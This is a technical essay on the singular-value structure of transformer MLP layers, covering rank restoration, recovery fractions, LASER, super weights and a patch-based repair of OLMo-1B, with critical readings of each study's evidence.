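The last objection seems the most serious. The study's deletion experiment was on an attention head. Removing a "fire" direction lowered the probability of the word "fire" more than removing other directions did, but removing a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. For MLP layers, the study shows that large singular directions often line up with groups of related tokens, especially in later layers, but it doesn't show that the model uses these directions as separate units.

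### An exact decomposition for bilinear layers

Decomposing W_in and W_out separately also leaves out the nonlinearity between them, so it can't show how a layer turns what it reads into what it writes. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this problem by changing the layer. A bilinear MLP is a gated layer without the Swish function:

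MLP(x) = W_out · ((W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_in · x))

Now choose an output direction u, such as the direction for a logit. Neuron j adds (u · w_out,j)(w_gate,j · x)(w_in,j · x) along u. The sum over neurons equals xᵀQx, where

Q = Σ_j (u · w_out,j) · ½ (w_gate,j w_in,jᵀ + w_in,j w_gate,jᵀ)

Q is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors e_i at right angles to one another. This gives

u · MLP(x) = λ_1 (e_1 · x)² + λ_2 (e_2 · x)² + …

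The sum is exact for every input, and one can compute the eigenvectors from the weights alone. No term multiplies the readings of two different eigenvectors, so each term can be studied separately.

For example, suppose a single neuron multiplies two inputs and writes x_1 · x_2 along u. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the decomposition is

x_1 · x_2 = ¼ (x_1 + x_2)² − ¼ (x_1 − x_2)²

The two terms cancel if only one input is present, and the result is 1 if both inputs are 1, so the pair of eigenvectors acts like a logical AND.

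Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer language model they trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories. They used SAE features as output directions. One feature was active on words such as "not" and promoted positive words such as "good". It activated only when the layer's input contained both a negation and a feature that promoted negative words. Two eigenvalues of its matrix Q stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. On inputs where the feature was active, the two corresponding eigenvectors alone predicted its activation with a correlation of 0.76.

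That circuit was hand-picked, but Pearce and colleagues also measured many features in three models of 6, 12 and 16 layers. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. These figures cover only inputs where the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other inputs. The approximation may therefore predict how strongly a feature is active better than whether it is active at all. The correlations also rose sharply when the SAE had trained for longer, so the low rank depends partly on the SAE that supplied the output directions.

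The evidence from small image classifiers is more direct, because the experiments changed the model or its input and measured the result. On handwritten digits, keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Models of the same size trained separately had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors, without running the model, to design patterns that made it misread digits.

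The method doesn't apply exactly to GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, whose layers aren't bilinear. Training new models with bilinear layers seems to sacrifice little performance, since Pearce and colleagues report equal loss for the same training time and slightly worse loss for the same amount of data. A researcher still needs meaningful output directions, and an eigenvector can mix several features. If no output directions are available, the researcher can apply an SVD to the whole table of weights linking each output to each pair of inputs, then find the eigenvectors for the directions it returns.

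### How much rank real MLP outputs use

Even if each output feature depends on only a few input directions, the layer as a whole may write in many directions, because different features can use different ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this using effective rank. They collected a layer's outputs over many tokens, subtracted the average, and took the singular values. Dividing each one by their sum gives shares p_i that add up to 1. Then

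effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. In the two-neuron example, the singular values of W_out have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so its effective rank is about 1.75.

MLP outputs had an effective rank of around 90% of the available dimensions, compared with around 60% for attention outputs. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap across the GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 families and on several datasets. There were exceptions, such as the last two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where MLP outputs also had a lower effective rank.

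They also measured how many directions the model needs by setting the outputs in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B to zero and then adding singular directions back, starting with the largest. Recovering over 99% of the lost performance at predicting text took 39.1% of the 4,096 dimensions (about 1,600) for attention outputs and 95.3% (about 3,900) for MLP outputs.

This makes it unlikely that a few large directions can replace a typical MLP layer on general text. But 99% is a demanding threshold, and the average loss over general text reflects everything the layer does. A single behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement, might need far fewer directions, and these may not be the ones with the largest singular values.

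### What the nonlinearity does to the spectrum

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, looked inside the layer, at the hidden values just before and just after the activation function. They trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style models with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each layer they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden units over a batch of tokens. Its eigenvalues λ_i are the variances along its main directions, and one of their summary measures is the participation ratio:

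PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Like effective rank, the participation ratio equals n when n directions share the variance equally. But variances are proportional to squared singular values, so the participation ratio gives more weight to directions with large variance. For variances of 18 and 2 it is 1.22, while the effective rank of the corresponding singular values is 1.75. Percentages based on the two measures therefore aren't comparable.

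In standard GPT-2 models, the participation ratio rose after the nonlinearity, whether it was GELU or ReLU, and the largest directions held a smaller share of the variance. This is possible for the same reason that a rank-one W_in can produce a two-dimensional output. Before the nonlinearity, the d_mlp hidden values can vary in at most d_model directions, because W_in computes them from a vector with d_model entries. The nonlinearity removes this limit. W_out then maps the hidden values back to d_model dimensions, so a rise in their participation ratio may not appear in the MLP's output.

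How much the participation ratio rises depends on the rest of the model and its training. When Jha and Reagen removed the normalisation steps, GELU barely changed the spectrum in the early layers, while ReLU raised the participation ratio by a factor of about 20 to 300 in the first two. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, also mattered. With AdamW, variance in the early layers was concentrated in a few directions before the nonlinearity, which then spread it widely. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the variance was already more evenly spread, and the nonlinearity changed it less. The models trained with Muon predicted text better, so a large rise can be a sign of an earlier problem rather than of a layer that works well.

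Jha and Reagen also found that the participation ratio before the nonlinearity had a correlation of −0.97 or stronger with validation loss during training, across eight layer widths. But any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated, so this is weak evidence that one causes the other. In gated layers, they compare W_gate · x with the product of both factors, so the change they measure comes from the multiplication as well as from Swish.

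### Do MLPs prevent rank collapse?

Theorists have also studied how MLPs affect rank, but usually the rank of a different matrix, which has one row for each token in a sequence. If its rank falls to one, which is called rank collapse, every token's vector is a multiple of the same vector, and the model has lost most of what distinguishes the tokens.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) that a network made only of attention layers approaches rank one extremely quickly as it gets deeper. According to Cirrincione, they described a tug of war in which attention lowers the rank and MLPs restore it.

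The experiments in *Attention is Not All You Need* are less clear about the role of MLPs. Removing the skip connections (the additions that carry the residual stream from layer to layer) from several well-known transformers made rank collapse quickly, and MLPs didn't seem to help. But the paper also warns that without skip connections, an MLP receives inputs very different from those it was trained on. In another experiment, which applied a single trained layer repeatedly, adding either MLPs or skip connections slowed or stopped the convergence.

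Cirrincione argues that skip connections are enough to prevent collapse, even without MLPs. In the main theorem, an attention layer with a skip connection and no MLP raises the rank of almost every input that is below full rank.

Taken literally, this theorem establishes very little. Matrices below full rank already have zero volume in the space of all matrices, so a claim about "almost every" one of them, measured by volume, is true whatever the layer does. There are also clear exceptions, such as when all tokens have the same vector, so attention gives them all the same output and the rank stays at one. The examples in the proof suggest that a version about typical low-rank inputs could hold. But the theorem concerns exact rank, which counts every direction, however small. A matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.000001 has rank two, although its effective rank is almost exactly one. Cirrincione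 also cites work in which skip connections prevent collapse only if the weights are large enough.

Cirrincione supports the theorem with a test on BERT-base. The rank of the token matrix stayed near 64 through all 12 layers with skip connections, but fell from 64 to 1 by layer 6 without them. This is good evidence that a trained BERT needs its skip connections. But both versions kept the MLPs, so the test can't show that skip connections alone are enough. The result also fits poorly with the paper's claim that MLPs are enough to prevent collapse, although the warning about unfamiliar inputs applies here too.

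On this view, MLPs are needed for nonlinear features. According to the abstract, no stack of attention layers can produce directions outside the span of the original token embeddings. But the paper's theorem depends on attention doing that, since rank can rise only if a new direction appears. Elsewhere Cirrincione makes the milder claim that attention can't produce nonlinear features as efficiently as an MLP. This is plausible, but none of the experiments test it. One could test the dispute more directly by training transformers with skip connections and no MLPs, then tracking the effective rank of the token matrix from layer to layer.

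## Restoring rank step by step and measuring what comes back

Effective rank describes how widely a layer's output spreads, but it doesn't show which directions a particular behaviour needs. To find out, one can remove the directions and measure the behaviour while restoring them.

### The procedure

This version uses W_out, because its pieces add up exactly:

1. Choose a behaviour, a score M for it, and a set of inputs. Split the inputs into a selection set, for making every choice along the way, and a test set.
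2. Run the intact model on the test set and record its score, M_full.
3. Split W_out into singular pieces and fix the order in which they will return, using only the weights and the selection set.
4. Remove every piece, keep b_out, and record the damaged model's score, M_0. State whether each removed direction now contributes zero or its average over the selection set.
5. Return the pieces in the chosen order and record M_k once k of them are back. Train nothing at this stage. A small trained patch can also repair a damaged layer, but perhaps by a new route.
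6. Check that the score equals M_full when all the pieces are back. If it doesn't, there is an error in the code.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with control orders.

An MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 pieces in W_out, so restoring them one at a time takes thousands of test runs. Doubling k each time, from 1 to 4,096, takes 13 runs. The starting layer can also keep some of its pieces, but M_0 is then that layer's score, and every later fraction depends on which pieces it keeps.

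The separate test set matters because, with thousands of candidate pieces and a few dozen prompts, some pieces will look useful by chance. The same procedure works on W_in, but the gain at each step then also reflects changes in which neurons are active.

### The recovery fraction

The recovery fraction from patching applies here too. After k pieces are back, it is

R_k = (M_k − M_0) / (M_full − M_0)

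For a loss L, where lower is better, one can reverse both differences and write the same fraction as (L_0 − L_k) / (L_0 − L_full). If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 5.0 after truncation and 3.5 after restoring some pieces, the recovery is (5.0 − 3.5) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 75%. If L is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, L_full is zero and the fraction becomes 1 − L_k/L_0.

The percentage recovered depends on the scale of the score. Perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts text, is the exponential of the average loss per token. In the example, perplexity falls from 148.4 after truncation to 33.1, compared with 20.1 for the intact model. That is a recovery of 90%, while the recovery in loss is 75%. Both figures are correct, but a recovery in loss can't be compared with one in perplexity.

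The fraction can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit difference and another subtracts 4, so that M_full is 1 and M_0 is 0. Restoring only the positive piece gives a recovery of 500%, and restoring only the negative piece gives −400%. A value above 100% means the partly restored model scores higher than the intact one, because the missing pieces suppress the behaviour. A value below 0% means the model scores lower with the restored pieces than with none of them.

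When M_0 is close to M_full, the fraction is nearly useless. If truncation lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, a random fluctuation of the same size changes the recovery by 100 percentage points. If truncation raises the score, the denominator is negative, and a recovery of 50% means that restoration has undone half of the improvement. It's better to report the raw scores in such cases, and sensible to include them beside the fractions in every case.

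Some papers instead report the share of original performance that a damaged model keeps, M_k/M_full. This ratio can be much higher than the recovery fraction. On a yes-or-no task where the intact model scores 80%, a model that guesses at random keeps 62.5% of the original performance but has recovered nothing.

### A behaviour that lives in the smallest direction

Suppose W_out has singular values of 10, 3 and 1, and on every test input the hidden activations have a dot product of 1 with each input direction. The layer then writes 10 along its first output direction, 3 along the second and 1 along the third. The behaviour is a logit difference that depends only on the third direction, so M_full is 1 and M_0 is 0.

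| Pieces back | Share of squared size | Share of the sum of singular values | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90.9% | 71.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A researcher who stopped after returning 99% of the squared size might conclude that this layer plays no part in the behaviour. Returning the smallest piece first would have recovered the behaviour completely with 0.9% of the squared size. A flat curve shows only that the pieces returned so far are not enough to recover the behaviour.

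"Energy" is a common name for the share of a matrix that some pieces account for, but it needs a definition because some authors add up squared singular values and others add up the singular values themselves. For the same single piece in the table, the first method gives 90.9% and the second gives 71.4%.

### Orders and their controls

Ordering by singular value uses only the weights, so it takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it ignores how strongly real inputs use each direction. To order by activation variance, a researcher multiplies each squared singular value by the variance of the hidden activations along that piece's input direction. If those variances were 0.01, 1 and 25 in the example, the output variances would be 1, 9 and 25, and the order would reverse. Variance depends on the text, so a researcher should recompute it on a different dataset to check whether the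 order changes.

Neither order takes the behaviour into account. To do that, one can estimate each piece's effect on M, either with gradients or by removing the pieces one at a time, and restore those with the largest effects first. This order usually gives the steepest curve, but it is also the most likely to mislead, since the pieces were chosen for their effect on the result being measured. Test inputs from the same template may not reveal the problem, so it helps to include some with different wording.

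Four controls cover most of the ways to misread a curve:

- **Random pieces, equal in number.** In the three-piece example, a single random piece recovers the behaviour one time in three, so the average recovery is 33%. Size order does worse than that.
- **Random pieces, equal in norm.** Large pieces change the output more than small ones. Scaling up the random pieces until they change it by the same average amount tests whether the amount alone explains the recovery. The scaled pieces are no longer the layer's own, so this control supplements the unscaled one.
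- **The reverse order.** If the top 100 pieces recover 90% and the remaining pieces recover 80% without them, much of the information is present twice, and the top 100 are sufficient but not necessary.
- **Unrelated tasks.** If the chosen pieces restore every task equally well, they keep the model working in general and have no special link to the behaviour.

Restoring the pieces in reverse order is the most important check on an order based on size, while an order chosen by effect should be tested on unrelated tasks. Random pieces are too weak a baseline for an order chosen by effect unless they are selected the same way. One can draw many random sets, keep the one that does best on the selection set, and compare it with the chosen pieces on the test set.

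### Why separate recoveries need not add

Like neuron contributions, recoveries add up if M is a logit difference and the researcher counts only direct effects, with the final normalisation held fixed. Once later layers respond to the change, they can combine two directions, so restoring both can recover more or less than the sum of restoring each alone.

Suppose two pieces write amounts a and b, each 1 when its piece is present and 0 when it is absent. If M is the activation of a later neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), either piece alone recovers 0% and the two together recover 100%. If instead M = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1), either piece alone recovers 100%, as do the two together. The separate recoveries sum to 0% in the first case and 200% in the second.

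A restoration curve credits the whole gain to whichever piece returns last when two pieces need each other, and to whichever returns first when either can substitute for the other. A common remedy is to average each piece's gain over many random orders, which approximates the Shapley value from game theory. This gives each piece 50% in both cases. The shares sum to 100%, but they don't distinguish the two cases. Reporting each piece's gain when it returns first and when it returns last preserves the distinction.

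Measuring accuracy adds another source of interaction between pieces. Suppose the right answer's logit trails the top logit by 1.5, and two pieces each raise it by 1. Restoring either piece alone leaves the model's answer wrong, but restoring both corrects it.

### LASER: when less rank gave better answers

The best-known truncation experiment on MLP weights produced recoveries above 1, though it wasn't about restoration. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced single weight matrices in a trained model with low-rank versions, without retraining. They called the method layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. Each intervention is defined by the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the maximum rank to keep. They searched for the best settings on 20% of each dataset and reported results on the other 80%.

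Their main case was GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of factual questions such as what Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is (French). The best single truncation raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% and lowered the loss from 5.78 to 5.05. (These figures are from the paper's results table. Its text gives the accuracies as 13.3% and 24.1%.) Of the questions the model already got right, the share it answered correctly in every paraphrase rose by about 25 percentage points. Truncating MLP matrices did harm in early layers but helped from around layer 20, most clearly for W_in. Truncating several layers by different amounts brought accuracy to 29.2%, though the paper labels this figure top-10 accuracy while comparing it directly with the 24.0%.

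To see why this happened, Sharma and colleagues looked at the questions that truncation had corrected. The intact model had mostly answered them with common words such as "the" and "of". With only the small singular pieces, which LASER removes, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. As they added the large pieces back, the answers turned into common words. This is rank restoration in reverse order. When restoration starts with the large pieces, accuracy on these questions rises and then falls.

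Sharma and colleagues suggest that the large and small pieces push the output toward different answers, and that the full matrix produces a generic word as a compromise. They also searched GPT-J's training data for passages mentioning both the subject and the answer of each question, and found that truncation helped most on facts with few such passages. If they are right, the model had learned rare facts weakly, and truncation removed the small pieces that were pushing it toward other answers.

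The account is plausible, but a simpler effect may explain part of the gain. "The" is often a reasonable next word, but CounterFact counts it as wrong. A truncation that only made function words less likely would raise accuracy without uncovering any knowledge. One could test this by blocking common words in the intact model and scoring the best answer that remains.

Removing the small pieces also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting its own training data. Its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after truncation of W_in, and to 4.9 after truncation of W_out. These increases are small, but they suggest that the removed pieces contain more than noise.

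The gains varied widely between models and tasks. Llama 2 improved only from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact, and GPT-J fell from 19.6% to 19.5% on HotPotQA, a set of harder questions. When GPT-J predicted a person's gender from a short biography, its accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20. If removing the whole matrix hurts performance on that task, the truncated model's recovery fraction is above 1 when measured by accuracy and below 1 when measured by loss.

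### Later evidence on small singular values

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares the small singular values of trained matrices with those expected in an untrained matrix. The singular values of a large random matrix follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the matrix is four times as long in one dimension as in the other, like many MLP matrices, they all fall between 0.5 and 1.5 times a constant that depends on the size of the entries. A singular value well below that range is a sign of training, just like one above it. In a square matrix the range starts at zero, so this comparison can't detect training from small values.

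In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the MLP matrices in a middle block had values both above and below the range. The input directions of these outlying pieces lined up unusually well with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs. For the smallest pieces, this alignment appeared only late in pretraining.

Staats and colleagues then divided each matrix's pieces into tenths by size. They removed one tenth at a time from every matrix of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most, but for W_in and W_out, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing some of the middle tenths. Importance can therefore fall and then rise again as the pieces get smaller, so a curve that restores them from largest to smallest would flatten out and then climb near the end.

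This contradicts LASER less directly than it may seem to. Staats and colleagues cut every block at once and measured general text prediction, whereas LASER's gains came from searching for the single cut that most helped on a question-answering task. Perplexity rose in both studies.

Staats and colleagues reconcile them differently, proposing that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and removed the smallest tenth of the pieces from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed within the error bars of the untouched model when they removed the pieces before fine-tuning, but dropped sharply when they did so afterwards.

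That is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can depend heavily on its smallest pieces. It's weaker evidence that the pieces were unimportant before fine-tuning, because a model trained after they are removed can learn to compensate. Pythia's results suggest the pieces did matter before, since Pythia hadn't been fine-tuned and still did worse without them. Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning small singular values might undo a model's alignment (its training to behave as its developers intend). This is worth checking, but fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions doesn't test it.

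### Two findings from 2026 that seem to conflict

Two papers from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about how abilities are distributed across the singular directions of MLP weights. One reports that general abilities are concentrated in the largest directions, while the other reports that reasoning is spread across all of them.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why a model breaks down after thousands of small edits to its stored facts. They rebuilt the MLP matrices of LLaMA3-8B from their largest singular components and tested the model on four language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the components that make up the top 5% of energy, measured as the sum of singular values, the model kept about 62.6% of its original performance. Each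 matrix has 4,096 singular values, so the top 5% of energy is at most 205 components, and fewer if the leading values are much larger than the rest.

The 62.6% is a share of the original performance. It equals the share of lost performance that was recovered only if the fully truncated model scores zero. That may be roughly true here, because some models that collapsed in the paper's later editing experiments scored zero or close to it on these tasks. More than a third of the original performance still depended on the remaining pieces.

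Zhang and colleagues also split the spectrum into ten groups with equal shares of the energy and added random changes of the same norm to the weights, one group at a time. Changes to the groups with the largest singular values did severe damage, while changes to the last three had little effect. The equal norm is a useful control, but it doesn't make the changes equal in their effect on the layer. For an input x and a change of norm ε to a group G, the expected squared disturbance to the output is about

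ε² · (average of (v_j · x)² over the directions v_j in G)

Staats and colleagues' alignment results suggest that inputs often vary most along the leading directions. When they do, a weight change of a given size alters the output more along those directions than along others. The leading directions may therefore be fragile because they receive large inputs, regardless of the task. A fairer test would compare weight changes that alter the output by the same amount.

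The strongest support for the claim comes from an intervention in which Zhang and colleagues filtered each factual edit so that it couldn't change the largest directions. After 10,000 edits, filtered models kept an average of 86% of their performance on general tasks, while several unfiltered editing methods had reduced it to almost nothing. But the filter also limited the total size of the edits. In one layer of GPT-J, the norm of the edited matrix grew from 106 to 20,947 without the filter and only to 163 with it. Almost any model would break if the norm of one of its matrices grew 200-fold. Comparing this filter with one that used randomly chosen directions and limited growth equally well would show how much the choice of directions matters.

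In *PALoRA*, Bilgin, Barry and colleagues (2026) studied how to teach a model new facts without damaging its reasoning. They first gave each singular value in the MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an adjustable multiplier z_i, starting at 1, and trained only these multipliers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This raised accuracy from 78.5% to 83.9%. They then marked the 64 singular values in each matrix whose multipliers had moved furthest from 1.

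These pieces were scattered over the whole spectrum. Only 2.3% of them were also among the 64 largest, compared with an average overlap of 1.6% for two random sets of 64 out of 4,096. Next, Bilgin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 new facts through a low-rank update to the weights, with a penalty that discouraged the update from writing along 64 protected directions per matrix.

| Protected directions | New facts recalled | GSM8K accuracy afterwards |
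|---|---|---|
| 64 most rescaled | 60.5% | 80.1% |
| 64 largest | 57.4% | 77.6% |
| 64 random | 61.3% | 72.6% |

The paper emphasises that protecting the most rescaled pieces worked best, but this preserved only 2.5 points more accuracy than protecting the largest pieces. When Bilgin and colleagues varied the number of protected pieces from 16 to 128, accuracy moved between 77.9% and 80.1% in no clear order, which suggests that the 2.5-point gap could be partly noise. Protecting the largest pieces preserved 5 points more accuracy than protecting random ones, so large directions matter for reasoning too.

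The paper also proves that the pieces relevant to a skill can't all be among the largest. The proof assumes, among other things, that the skill depends on a subspace nearly at right angles to the largest input directions, so the conclusion is close to the premise. Bilgin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens for a skill that lines up with those directions. The theorem explains how reasoning could be spread out, but only the experiments provide evidence that it is.

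Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model works when only the largest pieces remain, while Bilgin and colleagues measured which pieces training rescales to improve a skill and which are worth shielding from later updates. A piece can be essential without being rescaled. If the loss depends on a piece's multiplier z as (z − 1)², the gradient is zero at z = 1, so training leaves z there, yet removing the piece (z = 0) raises the loss by 1. Training may also amplify a piece that the original model barely used.

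The tasks also differ, since the language-understanding ones need one short answer while a maths problem needs a chain of steps. If a truncated model gets each of 100 tokens right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the answer, it gets only 37% of its solutions right. Reasoning might therefore seem to need more of the spectrum only because longer answers give the model more chances to make a mistake.

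Both findings can be true of the same model. The largest directions may carry what nearly every task requires, while each skill also relies on its own smaller directions. Rank restoration could test this by truncating a single model, restoring its directions in order of size, in order of rescaling and at random, and scoring both kinds of task after each restoration. The maths problems would be split into single steps to make the comparison fair. If reasoning depends on specific small directions, restoring them in order of rescaling should recover maths performance sooner than the other orders, but should have no such advantage on the language tasks.

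### Learning which directions to keep

Instead of fixing an order in advance, one can train a mask that selects the directions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, did this for all the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small. They fold each bias into its weight matrix by adding a constant 1 to the input, then apply an SVD to W_in and W_out separately. Each piece gets a mask value m_i between 0 and 1, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Gradient descent then minimises

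KL(intact model, masked model) + λ · Σ m_i

The first term favors predictions close to the intact model's, and the second penalizes each direction kept, so a larger λ keeps fewer directions.

A masked-out direction receives activations from a corrupted prompt instead of being set to zero. A direction with a mask value of 0.3 gets 30% of its input from the original prompt and 70% from the corrupted one. Because this is a form of counterfactual ablation, a small set of directions only has to carry the difference between the two prompts, as with the subject-verb agreement circuits.

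Ahmad and colleagues tested three tasks: naming the right person in sentences about John and Mary, choosing "he" or "she", and completing a number so that it is greater than an earlier one.

| Task | Directions removed | KL from intact model | Accuracy, masked / intact | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |
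| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 33% |

On the pronoun task, about 3% of the directions are enough to nearly match the intact model's accuracy, which is impressive. On the number task, the masked model and the intact one agree on the top token only a third of the time. This is less serious than it sounds, because many numbers can be correct and the top few may have similar probabilities, but it fits poorly with the paper's description of the impact as minimal.

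Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned masks matched the intact model much more closely than keeping the largest directions or a random selection did. This agrees with the three-value example, where size was a poor guide to what one narrow behaviour needed. But a mask trained on the task should beat a selection that ignores it, so the comparison is weak evidence that the chosen directions are meaningful units. The mask can also only choose among the given singular directions. If a behaviour uses a direction halfway between two of them, the mask must keep both.

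The percentages cover attention and MLP matrices together, so they don't show how much rank an MLP layer needs by itself. To measure that, one could train masks on a single MLP layer, sort its directions by mask value, and restore them in that order on new prompts. Mask values between 0 and 1 would have to be converted into decisions to keep or drop each direction. The resulting curve would show how many directions the behaviour needs at any level of recovery, whereas a trained mask gives only one point for each λ.

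## Repairing a damaged layer with a small trained patch

Rank restoration only returns directions that the layer had before. A researcher can instead leave the damage in place and train a few new weights to compensate for it. Both methods can bring the behaviour back, but only rank restoration brings back the original mechanism. A high recovery fraction after training is therefore weaker evidence about how the intact layer worked than the same fraction after rank restoration.

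For example, suppose a layer writes 2h_1 to one coordinate of the residual stream, where h_1 is the activation of neuron 1, and we delete the weight of 2. Restoration puts the 2 back. Suppose we instead train the weights of neurons 1 and 2, starting from zero, on text where the two neurons always have equal activations. The two weights get equal gradients, so both end up at 1 and the layer writes h_1 + h_2. On the training text this equals 2h_1, and the recovery is 100%. But on an input that activates only neuron 1, the repaired layer writes half as much as the original.

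### Super weights

Removing a single particular weight can break some models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call such a weight a super weight. All the super weights they list are entries of W_out, mostly in early layers, so each is one coordinate of a neuron's write vector.

Setting Llama-7B's super weight to zero raised its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.67 to 1,211. Its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

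This neuron has a very large activation on one token, usually the first. The super weight amplifies it into an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream, and that value persists through the later layers. Yu and colleagues call this value a super activation, and found that its size and position are the same whatever the prompt. To locate a super weight, they look for a layer where both the hidden activations and the output have a spike. The position of the spike in the hidden activations gives the super weight's column in W_out, and the position of the spike in the output gives its row.

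They also deleted the super weight and wrote the original super activation back in. By their calculation, this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because the repaired model's scores on two of the seven tasks match the intact model's to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is 31%. Perplexity fell only to 721, a recovery of about 10% when measured in loss. The super activation seems to explain only part of the damage.

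Very large activations may also have a low-rank cause. Wang (2025) reports in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* that the leading input direction of a matrix approximating the layer triggers them. If so, removing a layer's largest singular component might do some of the same damage as deleting a super weight.

It isn't clear how many models have super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. They zeroed two of the largest weights in five other models, and almost nothing changed. But a search by size could easily miss a super weight, because it need not be the largest weight. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similarly small set of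 crucial experts in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel MLPs.

### A one-row repair of OLMo-1B

OLMo-1B has two known super weights, both in row 1764 of W_out in its second MLP layer, at columns 1710 and 8041. An independent researcher deleted the first and tried to repair the model with a small patch. The project took about 16 hours on a laptop without a GPU.

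After the deletion, perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 rose from 17.4 to 2,884.3. The model now placed Tokyo "in the ocean" and then repeated itself. The researcher froze the damaged model and added a trainable vector Δ to row 1764:

W_patched = W_damaged + e_1764 Δᵀ

Here e_1764 has a 1 in position 1764 and zeros elsewhere, and Δ has 8,192 entries, one per neuron. Training took 400 steps, each on two passages from 2% of WikiText-2's training set. It minimised the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the patched model's.

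| Model | Loss | Perplexity | KL from intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.86 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Damaged | 7.97 | 2,884.3 | 5.03 |
| Patched | 3.23 | 25.2 | 0.37 |

The patch reduced the loss from 7.97 to 3.23, compared with 2.86 for the intact model, so it recovered 4.74 / 5.11, or about 93%, of the loss added by the damage. Calculated from perplexity instead, the recovery would be 99.7%, although the patched model's perplexity is still 45% higher than the intact model's. The patched model also identified Tokyo as being in Japan again.

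This patch could have restored the layer exactly. Deleting a weight w from row 1764 and column 1710 subtracts a rank-one matrix:

W_damaged = W − w e_1764 e_1710ᵀ

If Δ has w in position 1710 and zeros everywhere else, the two changes cancel. The trained Δ was different. Its norm was 3.01, while an exact repair's norm can't exceed the original row's norm of 1.14, because w is one of that row's entries. An exact repair also needs only one nonzero entry, but performance dropped significantly when the researcher kept only the 16 largest entries of Δ.

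The researcher also reported a cosine similarity of 0.13 between Δ and the original row, and called the patch orthogonal to the original. This cosine doesn't show whether the patch restored the deleted weight. The exact repair wouldn't have a cosine of 1, since the row has many other entries. A patch could contain the whole deleted weight and still have a cosine of 0.13, for example if w were 0.67 and the other entries added nothing to the dot product. The norm is better evidence, and comparing entry 1710 of Δ with w would be the most direct test.

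Training missed the exact solution, which isn't surprising. The gradient for each entry of Δ is the error signal at coordinate 1764 times the corresponding neuron's activation. Training therefore adjusts the entry for every neuron that is active where the error is large, and nothing in the objective favours changing a single entry. The patch may also have relied on neuron 8041, whose super weight remained in the same row, but the project didn't test this.

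The evidence doesn't fully support the researcher's conclusion that the patch built a new, distributed circuit. Like the deletion, the patch changes only coordinate 1764 of the layer's output. If the patch restores that coordinate's old value on every token, the later layers can work exactly as before, even though different neurons now supply the value. The researcher compared weights and predictions, but not the values of this coordinate.

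Another idea from the project is that the deleted weight served a "marine" feature. The damaged model's predictions had changed most on terms such as "American lobster", "North Sea" and "crab", and it sometimes repeated "mar". This hypothesis is untested. WikiText-2's validation text opens with an article on the European lobster, so the choice of sample may explain the pattern. Yu and colleagues also found that deleting super weights has the more general effect of making very common words and punctuation more likely. In Llama-7B, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. One could test the marine idea by comparing the added loss on marine words with that on equally rare words from other subjects.

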